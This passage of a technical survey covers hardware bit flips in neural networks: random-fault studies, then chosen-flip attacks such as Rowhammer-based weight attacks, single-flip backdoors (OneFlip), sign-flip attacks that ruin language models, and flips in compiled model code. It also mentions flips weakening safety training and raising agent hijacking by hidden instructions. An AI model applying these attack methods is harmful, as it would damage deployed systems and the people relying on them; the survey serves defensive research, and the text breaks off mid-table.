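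In a second experiment, Messer and colleagues injected errors into a Java virtual machine, which runs programs written in Java. The test programs were an expert system, a database, a compiler and a parser generator. Between 5% and 6% of errors in the machine's static data caused a crash or an incorrect result, as did 7% to 13% of errors in the heap, which holds the Java programs' objects. The software also accessed many more heap errors without harm, because Java's garbage collector periodically scans most objects to find memory it can free. The collector uses only some of their contents, mainly the references from one object to another, so most of the errors it encounters make no difference.

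Conventional programs survive most random memory errors, in large part because they overwrite the corrupted data. They constantly reuse memory for new data, and they usually write to a fresh page or stack entry before reading it. But inference never overwrites a model's weights, so a model survives a flipped weight only if the error has little effect on the result of its calculations.

### How image classifiers absorb flips

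A neural network can often give the same answer after a random bit flip. If a flip changes an 8-bit weight from 0.03 to −1.25, as in the earlier example, and the weight's input is 0.5, the sum it contributes to falls by 0.64. That change may be minor if hundreds of other products go into the same sum, and if the correct class leads the runner-up by 3, the classifier still picks it. The network outputs only the class with the highest score, so an error has no effect on the answer unless it is large enough to change which class ranks first.

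A floating-point weight has no such limit. In *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues studied LeNet-5, a small digit classifier whose 32-bit weights all lie roughly between −0.6 and 0.6. They flipped the 32 bits of a weight one at a time. Flipping the top exponent bit cut accuracy from 99% to about 10%, while flipping any other bit had little effect. A random flip in such a weight would therefore hit the top exponent bit about 3% of the time.

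They also found that the network's design can limit the damage. LeNet-5 normally applies an activation function to each layer's results that lets positive numbers through, however large. Replacing it with a sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, masked most of the harm from 20 simultaneous exponent flips but lowered fault-free accuracy by 1%. Averaging neighbouring values between layers helped less, and in a few runs the error still ruined the output.

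Abumandour (2024) found in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* that quantized weights mostly withstand random flips, but the high-precision tensors beside them do not. Heavy compression can reduce this resilience by removing the spare capacity that hides errors. In *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, Ribes, Malek and colleagues removed more than 87% of the weights from several image classifiers, replaced the rest with a small set of shared values and then quantized those values. The networks shrank by a factor of up to 86, and random single-bit faults could then reduce accuracy by up to 13.56%. Weight sharing is a plausible reason, since a flip in one shared value alters every weight that uses it.

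A network's ability to absorb errors also depends on the errors being isolated. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, simulated a processor in which one wire of the multiplication circuit was permanently stuck at 0 or 1. They tried 1,174 such faults on 8-bit classifiers. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell by an average of 72.7 percentage points. Most faults either did little or reduced the network to guessing. A stuck wire can corrupt millions of multiplications in the same way, so the errors do not average out. A stuck wire is a different fault from a flipped memory bit, and other programs that use the same multiplier would presumably suffer too. Still, the result weakens the general belief that quantized networks tolerate hardware faults.

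### Language models also crash

Ribes and colleagues assumed that a faulty parameter would never crash the program, only change its output. That is reasonable for weights, which are used only in arithmetic. But it means that the common view that conventional programs crash while models only become less accurate comes partly from which bits experimenters chose to flip.

Chai and colleagues instead flipped bits in GPU registers while six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters were running. One flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of doing this, eight flips would do so in 85.9% of runs. The flips therefore seem to have acted almost independently, with no threshold at which the model suddenly failed.

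Most failures from a single flip were crashes. In a separate series of 3,000 runs per model, Chai and colleagues counted 200 silent errors, which is about 1% if the count covers all six models. They identified the causes of more than 90% of the crashes, mainly illegal memory addresses and invalid register numbers. A GPU program constantly computes addresses to find the next block of weights, and one wrong bit can send it outside the memory it is allowed to use. In *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues also report illegal memory accesses among the sources of the crashes they observed under a neutron beam.

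Silent errors, by contrast, came mostly from wrong numbers, which caused 89% of the 200 cases. In one case, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10<sup>37</sup>. The other 11% came from wrong addresses that happened to be legal. Flips in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit register caused silent errors in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the lowest bits. Crashes were spread much more evenly over the bit positions.

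A language model, then, fails at the level of instructions much as one would expect of any program that handles addresses. But most of a large model's main memory holds weights, and a flip in a weight cannot directly produce an illegal address. The main memory of a server or an operating system contains many more pointers (stored addresses), lengths and other values that control what the program does next. The usual contrast, that conventional programs crash while models lose accuracy, should therefore mostly hold for flips in main memory, which are the ones Rowhammer causes.

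Within each family of models, the larger one had a lower vulnerability factor. But the larger model executes more instructions for each answer, so there are more chances for a fault to occur.

### What flipped weights do to answers

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how bit flips affect answers rather than individual words. They flipped one bit at a time in the weights or intermediate values of three language models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters, and tested the models on 13 sets of problems. Average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 on mathematics and programming.

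Flips in the early and middle layers did less damage than flips in the last three or four. Later layers rescale the numbers they receive and combine them with signals that bypassed the faulty step, so an early error can fade, but one near the output has little chance to. Steps that expand the data into a larger array diluted errors, and steps that compress it again concentrated them.

A faulty weight also affected long answers more than a single faulty intermediate value did. On one set of programming problems, the models averaged 42.4% without faults. When the fault occurred while the model was reading the question, the average was 40.2% for a faulty intermediate value and 38.2% for a faulty weight. The model reuses the weight for every later word, whereas a faulty intermediate value may have no effect.

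These losses look small because they average over many harmless flips. On the same problems, flipping a weight when the model chose its first word lowered the average to 37.4%, so the models lost about 12% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. This is close to the 7% to 13% of heap errors that harmed the Java programs, but that may be a coincidence. Huang and colleagues chose a component of the model first and then a location within it, so small components probably received more than their share of the flips.

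In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such errors on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools step by step. They flipped two bits in one random weight, because the ECC in modern GPUs corrects only single-bit errors, and compared more than 4,300 faulty runs with some 2,400 clean ones. With the faults, a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on smart-home commands fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its output was 51% longer on average.

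Nearly all of the extra output across the tests came from "token storms", in which the model repeats one word fragment until it reaches its length limit. In the multi-step tests, 11.3% of this model's faulty runs had a storm, and none of those runs recovered. In practice, a storm is like a lock-up, because the program keeps running but does no useful work. A second model had storms in only 1.3% of runs under the same kind of fault.

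Agents sometimes recovered from lesser errors. When a fault caused the 27-billion-parameter model to issue a malformed command to a tool, the model still finished the task correctly 24% of the time, for example by retrying when nothing had changed. Other faults produced valid but wrong commands, such as an unjustified change to a payment, which a format check would not catch.

Random flips had little average effect on how often hidden instructions in the data could hijack the agents, but a single flip could have a large effect. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had led to a hijacking and repeated it across all the tasks. The hijacking success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks set in a workplace chat program, while the agent remained as useful as before. They had picked this fault because it was harmful, so the result doesn't show how common such flips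 are.

### Programs and models in the same test

Some experiments have injected the same faults into neural networks and other programs. In *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues simulated faults in a GPU's circuits to learn what errors they cause, then used NVBitFI to inject those errors into six scientific programs and two image-recognition networks. Injecting only single bit flips would have underestimated the programs' error rates by up to 48%, and by 18% on average. The average covers all eight programs, so it doesn't show whether the networks were more vulnerable than the others. But a modest difference between two programs' measured error rates could come from an unrealistic choice of fault.

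Tests like this match the hardware and the faults, but the conventional side consists of scientific programs. These are the closest relatives of neural networks, because they also spend most of their time on arithmetic over large arrays. They say little about login tools or databases. The studies that do cover servers and operating systems used other faults and other definitions of failure:

| Study | Fault | What counts as a failure | Result |
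|---|---|---|---|
| Messer and colleagues, Linux | Simulated error at one memory address | Kernel reads the error | 10% of touched errors |
| Messer and colleagues, Java heap | Memory error in live data | Crash or incorrect result | 7–13% of errors |
| Chai and colleagues, language models | One flip in a GPU register | Crash or any change in the output | 21.7% of runs |
| Huang and colleagues, language models | One flip in a weight or intermediate value | Wrong answer | Accuracy down by up to 5 points |
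| Rubey and colleagues, smart-home agent | Two flips in one weight | Command not exactly right | Accuracy down by 4.2 points |

The figures of 21.7% and 10% do not show that language models are twice as vulnerable as Linux, because the location of a bit flip affects whether it does harm. A register holds a value that the program is about to use, while a random memory address may hold one that it won't need for an hour. Even studies of the same kind of model differ in which faults they include. *ReaLM* (2025) tests only errors in computation because it assumes that ECC handles memory errors.

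### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

Suppose one fault changes a weather program's result from 21.40 to 21.41 degrees, and another lowers a classifier's confidence in the right label from 91% to 88%. Both programs have failed if any difference counts as a failure, but probably neither has if only harmful differences count. A study that checked the weather program's full output but only the classifier's final label would record a failure for the weather program and a success for the classifier, so the network would look more robust only because its checked output has fewer possible values.

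Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can also understate how often flips do harm, because a model that answers at random is still right about half the time. On one set of these questions, the accuracy of the models that Huang and colleagues tested fell from 83.7% to 79.5% when a flip hit the calculation of the first word. If every harmful flip made the answer random, about one flip in eight would have to be harmful to produce this drop. Huang and colleagues also caution that a model already close to guessing appears resilient because it has little accuracy to lose.

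The size of a numerical error often indicates how much it matters, and an engineer can set a tolerance for it in advance. Wrong labels have no such scale, so the harm depends on which two labels the network confused and what someone does with the answer. People who use a classifier also expect some mistakes and may have planned for them, while a bank expects none in its ledger. But that planning may fail if a flipped weight makes the classifier mislabel the same kind of image every time.

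### A well-matched test

None of these experiments compares neural networks with conventional software under well-matched conditions. A well-matched test would run a database, a web server, a scientific program, an image classifier and a language model in turn on the same server, each fully loaded and answering a steady stream of requests. The experimenters would flip random bits across all the memory each program occupies, including its code and working data, and wait equally long after each flip. They would repeat the test with the two-bit errors that ordinary ECC cannot correct.

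Experimenters would count crashes, lock-ups, changed outputs and unacceptable outputs separately for each program, and would define what counts as acceptable before the test. They would need roughly 8,000 flips per program to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 6% one with the usual statistical confidence. They would also do some runs in a neutron beam to check whether the injected faults were realistic.

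The results would have to include failures per hour as well as failures per flip, because programs differ so much in size. If flips strike every bit at the same rate, a language model with 16 gigabytes of weights receives 16 times as many flips as a database that occupies one gigabyte. If 5% of the flips in the database caused failures, the two programs would fail equally often if about 0.3% of the flips in the model did.

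## Chosen bit flips in model parameters

The weights of the image classifier ResNet-18 take up about 93 million bits when stored as 8-bit integers. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 of these bits at random, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. When they chose the bits carefully, 13 flips cut accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

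Much of this gap comes from the rarity of dangerous bits. If 1,000 of the 93 million bits were dangerous, 100 random flips would have about a 0.1% chance of hitting any of them, while an attacker who knows where they are can flip them directly. Chosen flips can also add up. If each of 100 flips moves an output up or down at random by an amount *d*, they partly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 10*d*. An attacker who picks 100 flips that all move the output in the same direction shifts it by 100*d*.

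### The attacker's objective

Rakin and colleagues stated the attacker's task as an optimization problem. Let *B* be the bits of the stored weights and *B′* the same bits after the attack. For a batch of inputs *x*, the model's output is *f*(*x*; *B*). The loss *L* measures how far that output is from a target *t*, and the attacker wants to

maximize *L*(*f*(*x*; *B′*), *t*) − *L*(*f*(*x*; *B*), *t*)

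subject to *D*(*B′*, *B*) ≤ *N*

Here *D* is the number of positions in which the two sets of bits differ, so *N* is the maximum number of bits the attacker can flip. Rakin and colleagues used the undamaged model's outputs as the target *t*, so the attacker needs sample images but not their correct labels. With a different loss, the same formula describes other goals, such as making the model produce one particular wrong output.

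Nobody can solve this problem by trying every combination, because there are about 10<sup>94</sup> ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million. An attacker can instead use the mathematics for training neural networks as a shortcut.

### How gradients rank bits

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. A single calculation gives the gradients for all the weights. Training uses these gradients to find small weight changes that reduce the loss, and an attacker can use them to look for changes that increase it.

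For a flip, the estimated effect is

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

In an 8-bit weight, flipping bit *k* (counting from 0) changes the weight by 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps. Suppose the weight of 0.03 from the earlier example, stored as the integer 3 with a step of 0.01, has a gradient of −2. Flipping its top bit lowers the weight by 1.28, so the loss should rise by about 2.56. Flipping its lowest bit lowers the weight by 0.01, so the loss should rise by about 0.02. For another weight with a gradient of −0.001, flipping even the top bit should change the loss by only about 0.00128. If the first weight's gradient were +2 instead, flipping its top bit should reduce the loss, so an attacker would not flip it.

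Gradients reliably estimate a flip's effect only when the flip changes the weight slightly, and flipping a top bit changes it a lot. An attacker can therefore use gradients to shortlist flips, but has to run the altered model to see which ones actually damage it. Each flip also changes the gradients of the other weights, so the ranking goes out of date as the attack proceeds.

### The attacks of 2019 and 2020

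An attacker hardly needs to search for a damaging bit in a floating-point model, because nearly half of the weights contain a bit whose flip alone does serious damage. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) counted damage as serious if the model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy. In most of their 19 models, the worst flip removed over 90% of the accuracy. The proportion of vulnerable weights stayed close to half when they doubled the width of a network's layers, so larger models had more vulnerable weights.

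About half of the weights are vulnerable, rather than nearly all, because these networks mostly use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a flip greatly increases the magnitude of a negative weight, the result is usually a large negative number, which ReLU replaces with zero. When Hong and colleagues swapped ReLU for a function that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share of one small network's weights rose from 50% to 99%.

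They also simulated an attacker who cannot control where flips land. Using records of flippable cells from 12 sets of memory chips, they ran 25 attacks per set on the memory of a program running VGG16, a large floating-point classifier. On average, 15.6 of the 25 attacks caused serious damage, ranging from one on the least vulnerable chips to 24 on the most vulnerable. Only six of the 300 attacks crashed the program, because the model's weights filled most of its memory.

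Rakin and colleagues chose quantized models because floating-point ones seemed too easy to attack. Besides ResNet-18, they reduced 8-bit versions of AlexNet, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 to random guessing with a median of 17, 11 and 11 flips, respectively. Storing the weights in 6 or 4 bits instead of 8 made no clear difference to smaller networks. One classifier was most vulnerable in its early layers. Its accuracy fell to chance after 20 flips in the first layer, but was still 84.6% after 20 flips in the last. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as later layers process it.

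These attacks were simulations in which any bit could flip. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan used Rowhammer to attack models on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory, and searched only among bits that Rowhammer could flip in that memory. They reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing or below for 12 combinations of model and dataset, with between 2 and 24 flips each, and the attack took minutes. ResNet-18 needed 24 flips, compared with 13 in the simulation, and a likely reason is the limited choice of bits. The compact classifier MobileNet-V2 needed only two flips.

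Hong and colleagues had found only flips from 0 to 1 harmful in floating-point models, but more than 70% of the flips useful to an attacker in a quantized VGG-16 went from 1 to 0. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the top bit from 1 to 0 turns −3 into 125, as large a change as the reverse flip. Memory cells that can only flip from 1 to 0 are therefore useful for attacking quantized weights, though they are nearly useless against floating-point ones.

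### Why quantization still seemed to protect

Hong and colleagues also tested a version of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, quantized to 8 bits. The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49% to zero. Rakin and colleagues then showed that a combination of flips could still destroy a quantized model. Quantization is therefore not a complete defence, but it appears to make the attack much harder.

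Random bit flips did almost nothing. An attacker seemed to need to flip several specific bits in a quantized model, each in a memory cell that could flip in the right direction. Finding those bits required the model's weights and some test data. If the owner retrained the model even slightly, the list of bits could become useless.

This picture was accurate for the 8-bit weights tested, but it left out values stored at higher precision. Hong and colleagues had converted the parameters in all layers of their model to 8-bit integers, which may be why their test found no vulnerable parameters. Deployed models usually keep a few high-precision tensors.

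### Flips in high-precision tensors

In tests by Abumandour and colleagues on a quantized ResNet-18, one random bit flip in a 32-bit bias tensor lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a flip in an 8-bit tensor was zero. They then built an attack called CoarseHammer that targets the bias tensors. Flips there do more damage because of how a quantized layer computes its output. It multiplies pairs of 8-bit integers, adds up the products, and then adds a bias stored as a 32-bit integer. A sum of 1,000 products cannot exceed about 16.4 million, but each of the bias's top eight bits is worth more than that, so flipping any of them can outweigh the entire sum. The output then sits at one end of the 8-bit range for every image.

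The error also spreads through the network. In ResNet-18, a flip in a high-precision tensor changed a median of 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit tensor.

Because so many of these bits are harmful, CoarseHammer accepts a flip at any bit in the chosen tensors instead of searching for the best ones. Abumandour and colleagues tested it on six image and audio classifiers and four language models, in 1,000 simulated runs each. They allowed up to 32 flips for a classifier and 64 for a language model, and counted a run as successful if accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

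| | Six classifiers | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Flips allowed | 32 | 64 |
| Lowest success rate for any model | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| Highest median flips in successful runs | 14 (ResNet-50) | 24 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |

These figures assume that the attacker succeeds in flipping every bit they select. Flipping 64 bits chosen at random from all of a model's parameters barely changed the median accuracy of most models.

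CoarseHammer differs from earlier attacks mainly in how little the attacker has to know. Earlier attacks on parameters relied on at least part of the victim's weights, or on those of a related public model, and many also used test data. CoarseHammer needs no weights, gradients or data, but the attacker must know the model's architecture (the sequence of operations and the tensor sizes) and run a program on the same machine as the model. Other researchers have recovered architectures by using one program to observe another on the same machine.

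Retraining gives limited protection. Abumandour and colleagues kept training each classifier for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. Four of the six models fell to chance accuracy in every run. Training repaired some of the damage in the other two, but ResNet-18 still fell to chance in 92% of runs and ResNet-50 in 44%. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits did not help, because the biases still used 32 bits, and the attack succeeded in at least 94.6% of runs on those models.

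They also compared attacks on simulated memory with only one flippable bit in a hundred million. CoarseHammer reduced models to guessing in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks never did. But when a loss of a tenth of the accuracy counted as success, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in four of the 24 combinations of model and memory. On a real server with DDR4 memory, CoarseHammer brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing.

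### Single flips in ordinary weights

CoarseHammer avoids the 8-bit weights, but some of those are critical too. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) flipped the sign bits of weights in 48 ImageNet classifiers. Even 100,000 random flips often had little effect, but ten chosen flips cut accuracy by more than 60% of its original value in 43 of the classifiers.

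To explain which weights matter, they use an old approximation from research on shrinking networks. Training stops where the loss is close to a minimum, so its slope there is nearly zero and its curvature determines how fast it rises. Changing the sign of a weight *θ* moves it by −2*θ*. If *H* is the curvature in that direction, the loss rises by about

½ × (2*θ*)² × *H* = 2*θ*²*H*

With equal curvature, flipping the sign of a weight of 1.0 does 2,500 times as much damage as flipping the sign of a weight of 0.02. Most weights are small, so a random sign flip usually has little effect. This approximation is crude for large changes, but it explains the pattern in the results.

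A standard filter for detecting horizontal edges has the weights 1, 2, 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle and −1, −2, −1 in its bottom row. On an evenly lit patch of an image, the top and bottom rows cancel and the output is zero. If a bit flip turns the 2 into −2, the output for the same patch becomes −4 times its brightness, so the filter responds strongly where there is no edge, and all later layers work from that faulty output. A second flip that turns the bottom row's −2 into 2 makes the weights cancel again. Galil and colleagues found that such a pair of flips can do less harm than a single flip.

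Galil and colleagues cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50 by 99.4% with a single bit flip. They chose the bit by estimating the importance of the weights from one calculation with random input, so the attacker must be able to read and alter the weights but needs no real images. Such attacks also damage systems that use a classifier as a component. In Mask R-CNN, which finds and outlines objects in pictures, one flip in the underlying ResNet-50 lowered the standard score for locating objects from 0.38 to 0.01.

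This undermines the belief about quantization even for the quantized weights, where that belief is strongest. Most single flips in these weights are harmless, but some severely damage the model.

### Backdoors

An attacker who wants a model to still appear to work can plant a backdoor in it. The model then behaves normally until an input contains a secret pattern, such as a particular patch in the corner of a picture, which makes it give the answer the attacker wants. Attackers usually plant backdoors by interfering with training, but earlier researchers had also planted them by flipping several bits in finished models, mostly quantized ones.

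*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that needed only one bit flip in a floating-point model. It worked on several kinds of classifier and on four sets of images, including traffic signs. When an image contained the secret pattern, the model gave the attacker's answer 99.6% of the time on average. Accuracy on normal images fell by an average of 0.06%.

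An operator who monitors only accuracy would probably miss a drop that small among the classifier's ordinary mistakes. A test also cannot reveal the damage unless it happens to include the secret pattern. The flipped bit would not count as critical under the definition used for the DPU file, because it causes neither a crash nor a severe loss of accuracy.

Hong and colleagues had already found a simpler version of this problem. Flipping a single bit could make a small classifier mislabel one particular image while lowering its overall accuracy by less than 5%. Fewer parameters could be used for this than for general damage, but some pairs of labels had thousands of such parameters.

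### Language models

Flipping the signs of a few chosen weights can destroy a large language model's accuracy, even though the model has billions of weights. Galil and colleagues used 50 mathematics problems to test three models trained to reason step by step. Two sign flips took Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, from 78% correct to zero. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost 95% of its accuracy after four flips, and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano lost all of it after 17. After 100 random sign flips, Nemotron Nano still solved 92% of the problems, against 94% before.

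The two flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its answers degenerate into the same sentence over and over, much like the token storms that random faults can cause. This is surprising because the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each word fragment through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts", and the flips were in just two of them. A language model builds each new word from what it has computed for the earlier ones. Galil and colleagues suggest that the damaged experts corrupt some of those earlier results, which then spoil everything that follows, including words that bypass those experts.

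These models used floating-point weights, so exponent bits were an even easier target. One chosen flip in a top exponent bit reduced all three to zero. One flip in the top exponent bit of a random weight reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6%. In *SBFA* (2025), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan likewise reduced several language models to near-zero accuracy with one chosen flip, in more than one number format. They found critical bits in many layers and types of parameter.

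Quantized language models also have critical bits outside their high-precision tensors. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three in every 10,000, or hundreds of thousands of flips per trial. Most trials did little harm, but 26 of 500 made the model useless or nearly so, and the paper traced some of these failures to single bits.

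Bit flips can damage a language model in ways that an accuracy test would miss. *TFL* (2026), in a short survey of earlier attacks, describes one that makes a model's answers wrong but keeps them fluent. Bit flips can also weaken a model's safety training, so that it gives harmful answers it would otherwise refuse.

How easily an attacker can find a critical bit depends a lot on the model and the search method. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used each of five published methods to choose 64 bits in the 8-bit weights of three language models. They flipped each bit alone and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. The methods included those of Rakin and colleagues and Galil and colleagues, along with AttentionBreaker and Invisible Hands, both designed for language models. The table gives the number of bits, out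 of 64, that made the model lose at least a tenth of its accuracy when flipped.

| Method that chose the bits | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| Galil and colleagues, weights only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Galil and colleagues, with one calculation | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Invisible Hands | 5 | 0 | 1 |

AttentionBreaker succeeded with almost every bit in two models and with none in the third. Gemma looks robust under four of the methods, but the oldest method found five harmful bits in it, so a model that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

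The number format may explain why the weights-only method did poorly. In floating point, flipping the sign bit reverses a weight's sign, so the largest weights change the most. In the integer format that Wang and colleagues used, flipping the top bit of any weight in a tensor changes it by the same 128 steps, so choosing the largest weights gives much less advantage. Galil and colleagues also usually flipped several bits together, while this test flipped one at a time.

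As with yes-or-no questions, accuracy understates the damage because a ruined model still guesses some answers correctly. Llama-2 answered 47.1% of the questions correctly before any flip, and guessing would get 25% right, so a completely ruined model would lose only about 47% of its accuracy. The recorded loss was between 10% and 50% for 63 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits. But 61 of the 64 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 8 to at least 1,000, which suggests the model had almost stopped working.

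Flipping the bits found in a public language model can also damage other systems built on it. Wang and colleagues flipped AttentionBreaker's 64 bits at the same positions in three models that combine Llama-2 with image recognition, without searching again. Every flip cut each model's accuracy by at least half. Companies often build products on openly available models, so an attacker could use the public version to find which bits to flip in a product whose weights they have never seen.

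### How far to trust the numbers

Reports of 2, 13 or 24 flips are less precise than they sound. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, criticized how researchers measure these attacks. The attacker's objective includes a budget of *N* flips, but most experimenters had set no limit and flipped bits until the model's accuracy fell to chance. Real attackers can cause only a limited number of faults, and more faults increase the risk of discovery.

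Hector and colleagues trained five copies of each of two quantized classifiers, changing only the random starting values, and attacked each copy five times. The table shows how the average number of flips varied among the five copies. Both classifiers were about 88% accurate before the attack.

| Accuracy to reach | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6–3.6 | 3.0–4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4–6.6 | 6.6–9.0 |
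| 25% | 3.6–12.4 | 13.2–19.6 |
| 11% (almost guessing) | 7.0–27.4 | 42.6–113.2 |

The final drop in accuracy accounts for most of the flips and most of the variation. Reducing VGG-11's accuracy from 25% to 11% took more flips than reducing it to 25%, although few people would keep using a classifier that is right a quarter of the time. A study that reports only the final total therefore exaggerates both the effort a harmful attack requires and the differences between models.

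Some results depend on unusual models. A 2020 paper gave two averages for the flips needed to attack what was supposed to be the same VGG-11 model, 56.6 and 16.4. The same researchers later released a copy that needed only 10. Hector and colleagues found that nearly all of this copy's weights were close to zero, except for one per layer with a size of about 3. Quantization sets a layer's step size from its largest weight, so the step in such a layer is about 3/127, or 0.024. Flipping the top bit of any weight in the layer then changes it by about 3, far more than the size of most weights there.

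The attack's search can also miss the smallest set of flips. Hector and colleagues built a small network in which the standard attack concentrated on the last layer. When they restricted it to the first layer, it lowered accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. A published count is therefore only an upper limit on the number of flips needed. For example, Rakin and colleagues reported 11 flips for ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 2019, and Galil and colleagues needed one in 2026.

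This criticism weakens the case for using flip counts to rank models or to claim that a defence works. If a defence raises the average from 20 flips to 40, the improvement may be no larger than the difference between two training runs. The criticism doesn't undermine the basic finding that a few chosen flips can ruin a model. The attacks in the table need fewer flips and give more consistent results when the goal is less extreme. CoarseHammer also repeated its attack 1,000 times on each model with a fixed budget, and at least four out of five runs still succeeded.

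## Chosen bit flips in the code that runs a model

Attacks on a model's parameters leave its instructions intact. Those instructions are ordinary machine code, with the same kinds of loops, addresses and conditional jumps as any other program. Flipping one bit in the code can reduce a classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing, and the attacker needs to know less about the model than for most attacks on weights.

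### How a network becomes machine code

Developers describe a network as a graph of operations, such as convolutions and additions, and can run it in two ways. A framework such as PyTorch interprets the graph at run time and calls shared mathematics libraries for the heavy arithmetic. A deep-learning compiler translates the graph in advance. It converts the graph into an intermediate form, simplifies it (for example, by merging a convolution with the addition that follows), and generates machine code for a particular processor. The resulting program usually includes all the code for its arithmetic instead of calling outside libraries.

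The code for a convolution consists mostly of nested loops. In each round, the instructions compute the memory addresses of the next weights and inputs, load them, multiply and add them, and check whether to repeat the loop. The weights take up far more space than the code. The compiled ResNet-50 classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested were files of up to 90.7 megabytes, with at most 216 kilobytes of code.

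### Critical bits in compiled models

Chen and colleagues compiled four image classifiers and a generator of handwritten digits for ordinary x86 processors, using two compilers, TVM and Glow. They varied the training images, the number format and the compiler to produce 16 programs, then flipped the bits of the code one at a time. For classifiers, they used the strict definition given earlier, under which a bit is critical if flipping it reduces the model to random guessing without a crash. For the generator, they counted a bit as critical if flipping it changed what 85% of the pictures showed or made the pictures much worse on standard measures of image quality.

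Between 0.52% and 7.54% of the code bits in each program were critical. Across all 16 programs the share was 2.00%, an average of about 16,800 bits per program, and an attacker needs to flip only one of them. In one ResNet-50, a single flip cut accuracy from 87.2% to 11%. The generator and the classifiers were judged by different criteria, so the gap between the generator's 7.54% and the classifiers' maximum of 3.14% does not show that generators are more fragile. One flip made the generator draw only 1s and 9s, which could also bias any model trained on its pictures.

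In *BITSHIELD*, the same team (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also scanned 13 compiled classifiers and found that, on average, 2.88% of bits were critical. On average, about 80% of these critical bits, when flipped, made the classifier give most images the same label. An attacker might therefore be able to choose the label, although some labels are easier to force than others. In the earlier experiment, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing had 8,543 bits that forced one label and none that forced another.

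Compiler settings also affect the number of critical bits. When Chen and colleagues stopped TVM from merging operations, the code of one ResNet-50 grew from 311,808 bits to 809,744, and its critical bits rose from 8,091 to 27,328. When they instead turned off AVX2, a set of instructions that process many numbers at once, the code shrank but the critical bits rose from 8,091 to 10,999. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shorter replacement instructions have more similar binary encodings, so a flip is more likely to turn one valid instruction into another.

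### How one flip breaks a calculation

To find out why single flips do so much damage, Chen and colleagues examined 60 critical bits by hand, all from one compiled LeNet. They identified four causes:

| Cause | What happens after the flip |
|---|---|
| Broken data flow | The code reads inputs or writes outputs at the wrong address, so parts of a layer may overwrite one another |
| Broken control flow | A test always gives the same answer, so the code skips a calculation |
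| Broken data alignment | The code stores numbers a few bytes out of place, and later reads join pieces of neighbouring numbers into huge values |
| Broken instruction alignment | The processor starts reading an instruction at the wrong byte and misreads what follows |

One of the control-flow cases involves threads, the parts of a program that run in parallel. The program divides the work of a layer among its threads but may start more of them than the layer needs, so each thread first checks whether it has work and stops if it has none. The flip makes this check use a memory address instead of the correct number. The address is so large that the check finds no work for any thread, and they all stop without computing the layer. The program continues without an error message.

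Chen and colleagues examined 30 bits that were not critical in every version of the model, and 27 of these broke the data flow or the control flow when flipped. Among 30 bits that remained critical when the weights changed, data alignment was the most common cause, with 12 cases. The proportions could differ in larger models, although they report the same patterns elsewhere. None of the four causes is unique to neural networks, because other programs that process large arrays on several threads contain similar address calculations and checks.

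### Why quantization does not help

Quantization limits how far a flip can move a weight, but not the damage when a flip makes the code skip a layer or write its results to the wrong place, because those errors do not depend on the number format. Quantized models also need extra instructions to convert between integers and real values. The table compares three classifiers, all trained on CIFAR-10 and compiled with TVM, with their quantized versions.

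| Classifier | Code bits | Critical bits | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
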